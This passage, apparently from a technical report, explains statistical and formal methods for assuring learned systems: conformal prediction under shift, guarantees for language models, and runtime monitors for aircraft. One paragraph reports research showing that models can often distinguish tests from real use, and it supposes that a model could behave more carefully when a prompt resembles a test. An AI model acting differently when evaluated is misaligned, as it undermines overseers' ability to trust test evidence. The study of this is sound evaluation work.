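If there are no pictures from deployment, the shift budget has to come from judgment. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as an adjustable safety margin, as control engineers do, or estimating it from the most similar environments that have data, which assumes that the new environment resembles them.

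A team that can't justify any particular ε can instead report the largest shift at which its coverage guarantee still holds. For example, a threshold calibrated at 95% keeps 90% coverage for any shift up to 0.05. A commander can then decide whether the shift in the next theater is likely to stay within that limit.

### Data that drift

Conditions often change slowly, as with the seasons or a camera lens that gradually collects scratches, which makes recent data more relevant than old data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) allows more weight on recent calibration images, using weights that are fixed in advance rather than derived from a known change of mix. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average, over the calibration images, of how much swapping each image with the new one changes the distribution of the data, measured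 in total variation. For independent images, each of these changes is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions that the two images come from.

Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled pictures in order of time, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from one picture to the next. The newest calibration picture is at most 0.0001 away from the next picture, and the oldest is at most 0.1 away. With equal weights, the average distance is at most about 0.05, so coverage could fall by 10 percentage points, and a nominal 90% guarantee drops to 80%. If each picture instead gets 1% less weight than the next newer one, the average distance falls to about 0.01 and the guarantee rises to about 88%, but the effective sample size falls to about 200.

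The bound holds without any assumption about the drift, but it is informative only if someone can put an upper limit on its size. Nobody could measure a drift of 0.0001 per picture directly. A sudden change, such as the first snowfall, can put the next picture far from all the calibration pictures, and the bound may then guarantee nothing.

### Adjusting the intervals during use

If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The system keeps a current miss level, α_t, and uses it to compute the next interval. It then updates the level:

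α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each success raises the level by 0.0005.

The method's guarantee concerns the average miss rate over T predictions:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

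The proof first bounds the level between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below zero, the interval becomes the whole output range, so the next prediction can't miss and the level rises. If it goes above one, the interval is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the level falls. Summing the updates shows that the total change in the level equals γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses. Since the level stays within these bounds, that difference can't grow large.

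With a starting level of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the average miss rate can differ from its target by up to 0.18 after 1,000 predictions and 0.018 after 10,000. These limits hold for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because the system receives true answers during deployment.

The bound guarantees nothing about a particular moment. Starting from a level of 10%, it takes 23 misses in a row to push the level below zero. If the taxiing network made one estimate a second and the plane moved at 5 meters a second, the plane could travel 115 meters with every interval wrong. If the network became so bad that every interval shorter than the whole taxiway missed, the method would soon give the whole taxiway as its answer about nine times out of ten and miss the rest of the time, which would still meet the promised long-run miss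 rate of 10%.

A step size of 0.05 would shorten the initial run of misses to three and reduce the limit after 1,000 predictions to 0.019. But the intervals would vary much more from one picture to the next, because each miss would change the level by 4.5 percentage points.

Adjustment also requires the true answers. A taxiing aircraft would need another instrument to measure its offset, such as a precise satellite receiver, and the camera would be mostly unnecessary if that instrument were always available. In combat, the correct label for a target may never become known. The method is better suited to predicting how other vehicles will move, because the system can observe where they went a second later, and researchers have often used it for planning around moving obstacles. Rahaman and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each run instead of a long-run average, so they looked for another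 way to update the intervals.

### Generating data for a new environment

Rahaman and colleagues assume that the environment changes mainly through a quantity the vehicle can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generator on data from environments with different values of that quantity. In a new environment, the vehicle measures the current value, generates synthetic prediction errors for it, and uses them to calibrate regions around the other vehicles. It then adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic and real errors, which is the shift budget again, but applied to a smaller gap. A planning program keeps the vehicle out of these regions.

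They tested this, with a coverage target of 90%, in a simulated two-lane corridor where a vehicle has to avoid two others. They measured how fast the other vehicles moved sideways during a short observation period. They built ten environments in which the other vehicles headed for progressively different points across the corridor. They trained the generator on every second environment and tested on all ten.

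When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating once on the original data often led to collisions, and calibrating on synthetic data without the margin led to some. With the margin, coverage reached the target in all ten environments and there were almost no collisions, whether the team estimated the margin from test data or derived it from the generator's measured error. When the vehicle replanned at every step, the weaker methods still had poor coverage, but even they had fewer collisions because replanning corrected many bad predictions before they did harm.

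The ten environments differ along a single scale, and four of the five unseen ones lie between two that the generator trained on, so the experiment tests interpolation. A wet road might lengthen braking distances without changing the other vehicles' initial sideways motion. The vehicle would then measure the same value as on a dry road, and the generator would produce errors for a dry road. The approach assumes that such environments don't occur.

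Planning may also be too slow. It took about 42 milliseconds per step without the generator and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, while each step of the simulated vehicle lasted an eighth of a second.

### When others react to the controller

All these methods assume that the shift comes from outside the system. But a new safety margin changes how a vehicle drives, and other road users respond, so the data used to set the margin go out of date. Scarbro and colleagues left the remedy of recalibrating repeatedly under the new controller to future work, and other researchers have simulated it.

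Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that cross paths and avoid one another. They compared calibrating once on 1,000 runs with calibrating four times on 250 runs each, driving with the updated margins in between. In each round of another version, they also retrained the program that predicts the other vehicles' movements. A run succeeded if the main vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

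| Method | Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed: misses | Successful runs | Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed: misses | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so always adding a little extra margin would not correct for the reaction. With two vehicles, the excessive caution sometimes caused a deadlock in which neither moved.

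With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining produced a miss rate slightly above the 10% target. The table gives the miss rate per prediction, and the share of runs with at least one miss is probably higher. Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if each change in margins leads to a smaller change in the next round. In the three-vehicle case, however, the margins began changing again when they ran the process past four rounds. Their safety guarantee applies only after the margins settle.

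Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. The safety radius is the distance by which other agents may stray from their predicted paths. The guarantee assumes that when this radius changes, the other agents' paths change by at most κ times as much. Suppose a car starts with a radius of 2 meters, κ is 0.5, and data from the first round show that 0.8 meters would have been enough. Reducing the radius straight to 0.8 meters is a change of 1.2 meters, so the others could stray up to 0.6 meters further, or 1.4 meters in total, which is more than the new radius. Reducing it to 1.2 meters is safe, because the change is 0.8 meters, the others can stray at most 0.4 meters further, and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The next round starts from 1.2 meters.

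The rule was tested on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a prediction that ignores this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs and a coverage target of 90%. With the correction, coverage stayed at the target in every round while the radius shrank to about 0.78 in the simulation's units. When the method recalibrated without the correction, coverage fell close to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius settled. Coverage also fell to near zero with methods that calibrated only once. Coverage here is the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region, so a miss does not mean that the car hit anyone.

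The second test is much less informative. One simulated quadcopter flew among five others, and the corrected method reduced the radius from 8 meters to about 1 meter within five rounds. But all the methods, including the uncorrected ones, avoided every collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behavior. The researchers also used κ = 0.6, although their proof that the radius settles requires a κ below one third. The radius settled anyway, but their theorem doesn't explain why. (The safety guarantee for each round needs only κ below 1.)

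Cherenson and Panagou extended this approach to teams of robots in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They treat each mission as one data point because robots in the same mission affect one another's errors. Engineers can also specify that, for example, four of five robots must stay within their limits. In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, with a target of 90% coverage for each type. After five rounds of 500 missions, measured coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones. Coverage exceeded the target because the correction allows for the worst reaction within the limit.

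In a second simulation, ground and aerial robots kept formation while avoiding obstacles. Without the correction for their own changed behavior, coverage fell below 90% and more robots collided with obstacles after the first update. When each robot was calibrated separately, coverage for the aerial robots also fell below the target after the fifth round. The limits on the reaction were about 9 and 10, much higher than in the load-carrying task. By the arithmetic of the car example, each round can close only about a tenth of the gap between the current margin and the margin the data support, so the team needs many rounds before the margins become much smaller.

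These guarantees depend on how well engineers can justify the limit on the reaction. In the load-carrying task, Cherenson and Panagou derived the limit from the controllers' equations and from assumed bounds on the force errors, and all their simulated comparisons stayed below it. Engineers can do this for robots they designed, but for pedestrians they would have to estimate the limit from observed behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. An opponent may violate that assumption. For example, someone could move a painted line only when the aircraft comes close enough, so that a small difference in its path causes a large change in what the camera sees.

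## Guarantees for large language models

The taxiing network's errors are easy to measure because it returns two numbers, whereas a large language model returns text. The model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes an answer by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) attributes such models' lack of any default guarantee of correctness, logical consistency or safety to this sampling.

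Every part of a guarantee is harder to state for text. A program can check whether an aircraft stays within 1.5 meters of a line, but nobody has written a specification for "this summary of an intelligence report is accurate and omits nothing important".

Language models also have no natural set of inputs to prove things about. The proofs about photographs covered small changes in pixel values, which leave the right answer the same. In text, similarity in tokens is a poor guide to similarity in meaning, because adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while rewording the whole question may leave it unchanged.

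There is also no agreed deployment distribution. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, promises commercial AI models to three million civilian and military personnel. Some will ask for help with travel forms and others with battle plans, and their questions will change as they learn what the model does well. Vendors also replace the models often.

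### A search for theory and a 30-day deadline

DARPA's AI Quantified program tests a hypothesis about this problem. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* page, mathematical foundations, combined with better measurement and modeling, can guarantee what an AI system is capable of, when a capability will or won't appear, and why. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels:

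- *A specific problem.* From a model's results on some test questions, researchers predict its results on others. The target is a prediction within 5% of the measured value.
- *A class of problems.* The prediction covers a whole region of related problems, such as a type of reasoning or a subject area.
- *Natural classes.* Researchers start from a class of problems and work out which model design suits it. The call's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would do better at logical reasoning.

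Success at the first level would leave performance in deployment uncertain. The call suggests holding out some questions from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and predicting the results on them. These questions come from the same source as the rest, so accurate predictions would be evidence about new questions from that source, but not about the questions soldiers will ask.

The program doesn't seem to have published a guarantee for a full-size model yet. Kitware leads the program's testing, and its *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) explains how its software compares the theorists' predictions with the behavior of real models, but gives no figures for how often the predictions held. In July 2026 the program's manager, Patrick Shafto, wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that the field had "essentially no way to guarantee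 or even predict performance in deployment".

The January memorandum orders the Pentagon's chief AI office, without waiting for such a theory, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum repeated the deadline. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the June document made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office responsible for it or direct money to it.

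Testers must start collecting evidence again each time a model is replaced, though there is a reasonable case for replacing models quickly, since a newer model is often more accurate and good evidence about an inferior one isn't worth much. Suppose testers want to show that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than one in 1,000 questions of a certain kind. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 answers, none of them harmful. The model can write these in an hour, but grading them takes about 500 hours if an expert needs ten minutes for each. That is 21 working days for three experts, or nearly a month spent on one kind of question and one model. The Pentagon has cleared eight vendors for its most highly classified networks, up from one, and its test manual excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature.

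### Rewording the question

Testers can quickly measure whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by AI Quantified, tested 13 models on questions from four benchmarks. Another model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. The team switched off random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording.

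| Model and benchmark | Correct in the original wording | Correct on average over all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 32B, school mathematics | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, questions about common misconceptions | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39% |

A question has mixed results if, for example, the model answers it correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Individual answers were much less stable, and for up to 23% of questions the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings.

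On school mathematics questions, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the paraphrases than on the original wording. One possible reason is that the original questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since human annotators agreed that it was the same in only 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked. But stricter filtering did not change the conclusions.

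Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering gave more consistent answers. The study includes no model released in 2026, so its percentages probably overstate the problem for the newest ones. But size alone doesn't remove the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion weights on multiple-choice questions and found that rewording only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a small fraction of models stayed stable when researchers paraphrased the questions.

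Average accuracy may be good enough for a team choosing between two models, because it changes little when questions are reworded. But an officer who asks one question in one wording needs that particular answer to be right. Even if GPT-4.1 answered a school mathematics question correctly in a test, it may get the same question wrong when a colleague phrases it differently.

### What an error bar on a benchmark covers

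A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, who also recommends widening the margin when questions are related, such as several about the same passage, because they provide overlapping evidence.

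Some published margins of error cover only the randomness of a model's sampling. The developer asks the model the same questions several times and reports how much the score varies between runs, which doesn't show how much it would vary with different questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that OpenAI resamples attempts at the same problems in this way and itself warns of "overly tight confidence intervals". The paper advises readers to treat such margins as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

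In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with only 37 questions, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.08. The choice of questions added a standard error of 0.15, for a combined error of 0.17. A margin of error based on reruns alone would therefore have been less than half as wide as it should be. Comparing models with a sample of people added further uncertainty. The best estimate for GPT-5 was the 98th percentile of human performance, but with all three sources of uncertainty included, the lower 95% confidence limit was the 86th percentile.

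Grading also adds error. Developers often use another language model to judge free-form answers, and in the pipelines that *Hidden Measurement Error* examined, averaging over several judges reduced the variance more than any other change. Testers can make the margin of error account for differences in wording by randomly choosing each question's phrasing from the ways real users write. But a margin of error from a test on school mathematics does not apply to questions on other subjects, such as a jammed radio.

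Even a test with the right questions can mislead if the model can distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a randomly chosen test example above a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently in tests, and newer models may be better or worse at recognizing them. But it means testers have to justify assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If a model is more careful when a prompt resembles a test, then 2,995 answers without a failure bound its failure rate only on prompts that resemble tests.

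### Conformal methods for generated answers

A classifier's conformal set contains labels from a fixed list. Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question, so researchers have changed the procedure in two ways.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that samples several answers from a model and uses calibration data to decide when to stop. The set of answers contains at least one acceptable answer with a probability the user chooses. The user still has to find that answer in the set. If a model can't produce an acceptable answer to a fifth of the questions, however many answers it generates, no stopping rule can achieve a 90% probability.

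Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete doubtful claims from a single answer. Here is how that works with 99 calibration questions and a 10% miss rate:

1. The model answers each question, and a program splits each answer into separate claims and gives every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. People mark each claim as true or false.
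3. The score of an answer is the highest confidence that any of its false claims received, or zero if it has none.
4. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.7.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.7 or less.

If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the ranking argument for the taxiing intervals applies unchanged, so there is at least a 90% probability that none of the remaining claims is false. Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness levels of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

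The guarantee covers only false claims, so an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct. Claims are classed as false according to the annotators' judgment or their reference documents. The probability is only an average, like the coverage of the taxiing intervals, so every answer about a newly fielded radar could still contain a false claim. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, extended the guarantee to groups of questions named in advance, and let the promised level vary between questions so that the system had to delete fewer claims.

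Replacing the model takes more work here than for the taxiing network. The measured offset of a taxiway photograph stays valid for any network, so engineers can recalibrate a new one on old photographs without new measurements. A new language model writes new answers, so someone has to judge many of the claims in them again.

### Compression bounds and next-token loss

PAC-Bayes theory has a simpler relative, based on how short a description of the trained model engineers can write. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves the standard version for a model that makes no errors on n independent examples:

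true error ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

L is the length of the model's description in bits, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. The formula extends the zero-failure rule. A model whose true error rate is ε has at most an e^(−εn) chance of getting n independent examples right. For one model chosen in advance, engineers could set this equal to δ and solve for ε. But training chooses the model after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. Each candidate gets a share of δ that halves with every extra bit of description. Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the formula.

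With a description of 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the error is at most 7%. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, has a description of 32 billion bits, so the bound exceeds 100% unless there are more than 22 billion independent examples. The theorem also requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the examples, and the training error to be zero, which is impossible when the task is to predict the next word of ordinary text.

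In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used a version of the bound that allows errors. They trained a model of GPT-2's design, with 124 million weights, to be highly compressible, and treated each document as one independent example. They bounded its average next-token loss at 12.1 bits per token, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 4,500 tokens. Guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens gives 15.6 bits. They also showed that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time. This was the first such result for a language model that guaranteed anything, but the guarantee was weak.

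Later in 2024, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents, which made n far larger. They obtained informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. The claim is narrower, though, because it covers only the average loss on newly drawn next tokens that follow passages already in the training text, and not the loss on a new document. The proof in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes that contexts with similar numerical representations have similar parameters, much as test planners assume that performance changes smoothly between tested hours.

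These results bound how well a model predicts text, not how often its statements are true. A model with a very low loss will accurately predict a false belief that appears often in its training text. Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it, and the bound for the earlier weights doesn't carry over to the new ones.

### Compact proofs about tiny transformers

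Proofs about a language model's answers exist only for toy cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. In the main case, the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves that its accuracy is above 99.9%.

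Working out how the weights do the job made it possible to write proofs that take less computation. The model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof can check small combinations of numbers instead of complete inputs. One such proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, guaranteed an accuracy of about 98%. Even shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. They leave out the many small irregularities in the weights that don't fit the explanation, so they must use the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up.

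Researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models, all with a single layer and a precisely defined task. If the work in a proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires checking 125 trillion combinations. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, since the number of possible 1,000-token prompts has about 4,700 digits. The larger obstacle is that a commercial model has dozens of layers and nobody has a complete explanation of what they do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behavior of the most advanced systems, but suggests formal verification for the code those systems write.

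### Checking each answer

Verifying a model's answer can be far easier than verifying the model. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The guarantee that an accepted proof is valid therefore doesn't depend on how often each kind of question occurs, how the user worded the question, or whether the model recognized that it was being tested. It also still holds when a new release replaces the model.

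Programmers can do the same with code. For *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), the AI model Claude helped write software in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. The F* checker and the automatic theorem prover Z3 then verified that the code uses memory safely, does what its specification requires, and finishes. Claude also helped with two parts that the proofs don't cover. One is a network driver, which another layer of software isolates from the rest, and the other is the configuration for this isolation. The paper lists the configuration's correctness as an assumption.

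A check of this kind is only as good as the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice that this is missing. The same applies in mathematics, where Lean can confirm a proof of a theorem that isn't quite the one its author meant. (Kitware reports that AI Quantified researchers now use AI to translate their own theories into Lean, which can confirm the derivations but not that the assumptions fit a real model.)

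Reliable checks also make it safe to try again. If a model finds a valid proof in 2% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one, and the failures only use computing time. Repeated attempts become dangerous when the check is unreliable. For example, a second language model that wrongly approves 1% of bad answers has a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 such answers.

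Some ordinary algorithms take a prediction as advice and have a theorem that limits the damage from bad advice. A language model could supply the prediction if another program converted its text into a precisely defined object that meets the theorem's conditions. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) found no unconditional proof of this for a particular language model, and no result that extends such a guarantee to free-form text.

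A program can often check only part of a military question. If a model proposes a target, a program can verify that the coordinates lie inside the permitted area and outside every listed hospital. It can't verify that the building is a command post, because no formal definition connects the term "command post" to the imagery and reports given to the model.

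## Runtime monitors and assurance cases that combine the evidence

Test results, proofs and statistical bounds hold only under the conditions that were tested or assumed, so engineers also try to keep a system within those conditions while it operates. A runtime monitor checks the system's inputs, outputs or physical state and triggers a fallback when they leave an accepted range. If the fallback is a simpler, already verified controller, engineers call the arrangement runtime assurance.

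Pairing a complex controller with a simpler one is a practice older than neural networks in aircraft. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. The Simplex architecture is a general version of this design. It depends on a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the vehicle back to safety. The complex controller can give any command inside that region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary. For a taxiing plane, the boundary has to lie well short of the pavement's edge, because a plane about to roll off cannot stop in time.

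Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the network, which they can retrain without losing the verification evidence. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a talk on work by Collins Aerospace, describes this as the long-term goal of ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, so that developers can eventually keep changing a complex function after certification without recertifying the vehicle.

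### Normal, slow or halt

In the first phase of DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace built this kind of protection around the taxiing network. Three monitors estimate the plane's distance from the centerline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocity that a satellite receiver measures. The system prefers this estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the centerline in the camera picture with conventional edge detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger likely error, and it also corrects the GPS position.
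- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. The system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager turns it into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training images. This check helps determine when the plane can return to normal after slowing or stopping.

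The contingency manager has to consider where the plane would come to rest as well as where it is. Suppose the pavement ends 8 meters from the centerline and the plane is heading away from the line at 10 degrees. The brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second, and the position estimate may be off by 1.5 meters. These figures are invented, except for the distance to the taxiway's edge. At 5 meters per second, the plane needs 12.5 meters to stop and drifts 2.2 meters sideways while braking, so the manager must command a halt when the estimated offset reaches 8 − 2.2 − 1.5 = 4.3 meters. At half that speed, the plane drifts only 0.5 meters, so the halt can wait until 6 meters. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover, so the plane makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

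The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, because small errors in acceleration build up. A sensor that reads 0.01 meters per second squared too high puts the position off by half a meter after 10 seconds, 1.5 meters after 17 seconds and 18 meters after a minute. If an opponent jams GPS while snow hides the centerline, the plane has to stop within about 17 seconds.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code meets them. To test the whole system, they trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the plane safe. These were demonstrations with faults the team had planted, and Cofer gives no failure rate.

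He also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because stopping the plane is usually safe. It's harder in flight, where the plane can't stop. The program next worked on collision avoidance in flight, using a conventional avoidance function as the backup. Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of such a system in 2022.

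*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes the taxiing controller and a simplified aircraft while allowing the network to output any estimate, to work out which estimates would keep the plane safe. Engineers can then check a network's estimates against this condition, whatever network they install.

### Learned controllers in a fighter

In December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program began flying learned controllers in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified to run experimental control software. In April 2024, DARPA announced that the X-62A had flown mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

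Safety pilots sat in the cockpit during these flights and could switch off the learned controller. The aircraft also returns control to the standard F-16 system when experimental software exceeds preset limits. The team increased the difficulty in steps, starting with defensive maneuvers before allowing nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

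The flights show that the protection was practical, but they give only weak evidence about the learned controllers. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, the zero-failure rule would bound the takeover rate at 13% per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. A human pilot is also an unusually good monitor, who can notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. An aircraft without a cockpit has no pilot aboard to do this.

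*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) considers a runtime assurance system that can automatically replace neural-network autopilots flying in formation. It prevents collisions and enforces a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. Fighters already have a similar system to avoid hitting the ground. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes NASA's work on this technology, which began with F-16s and later extended to small drones and light aircraft. The system keeps predicting escape paths, compares them with the terrain, and takes over when it determines that the aircraft must evade. It can do this without detecting whether the pilot has fainted or the software has failed.

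### How much a monitor lowers the failure rate

Suppose 5% of runs meet a condition outside the taxiing network's operating envelope. As with the untested snow, if the network fails in all of those runs and in at most 1.5% of the others, its total failure rate could reach 6.4%.

Now add a monitor that misses 10% of the outside conditions, and assume that the plane stops safely whenever the monitor catches one. The total is

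0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.9%

If the monitor misses 80% of the kind of condition that the squadron actually meets, the total is

0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.4%

Most of the benefit is gone, although the monitor is the same and its test results are still correct. Testers could have established the 10% rate by exposing the monitor to 29 independent unfamiliar conditions and finding that it caught them all. But they could only test conditions they had thought of, such as dusk, fog or glare. The rate applies to conditions like those, and testers can't draw a random sample from conditions that nobody has thought of.

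The 5% share of outside conditions is also an estimate about future use. If a war raises it to 30%, the two totals become about 4% and 25%.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The GPS monitor reacts the same way to firefighting foam, snow and a mat over a bomb crater, because it measures only the plane's position. Many learned components have no such independent check. A target classifier, for instance, usually has nothing to compare its answer with, so its monitor has to estimate whether the image is unlike those the classifier was trained on.

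Vanderbilt University, one of the teams in Assured Autonomy, built monitors of this kind. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes one that uses a second network, trained to compress pictures and redraw them. It redraws familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the redrawing error serves as a strangeness score. The monitor compares each score with those of a set of calibration images, as conformal prediction does, and computes a p-value: the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. It then combines N p-values, p₁ to p_N, into one number:

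M = ∫₀¹ (ε·p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε·p_N^(ε−1)) dε

M grows when many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.05 give about 2,100. For familiar inputs with independent, evenly spread p-values, M averages 1, so the chance that it reaches 100 is at most 1%.

This limits false alarms but not missed detections. Familiar pictures are enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on what the unfamiliar pictures look like. Successive camera pictures also aren't independent. Koutsoukos acknowledges this and treats a short run of them as approximately exchangeable.

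Boeing supplied airport images showing airplanes, ground vehicles and people. The Vanderbilt team left people out of the 23,403 training images so that they could serve as the unknown class. The test set had 3,249 images of known classes and 1,135 of people. Given one random test image of a known class and one of a person, the monitor rated the image of the person as more unusual about 85% of the time.

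A working monitor needs a fixed alarm threshold. If the scores for familiar images and images of people follow bell curves of equal width (an assumption, since Koutsoukos gives only the 85%), a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of familiar images misses about 80% of the images of people. Lowering the miss rate to 10% raises the false alarm rate to about 43%. The same detector could have either of the miss rates in the failure-rate example, depending on how many needless halts the squadron tolerates.

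Better detectors would improve this trade-off, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no detector can work everywhere. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which make up an unknown share of the total. Detection counts as learnable if, as the data grow, the algorithm's performance approaches that of the best available detector under every permitted distribution.

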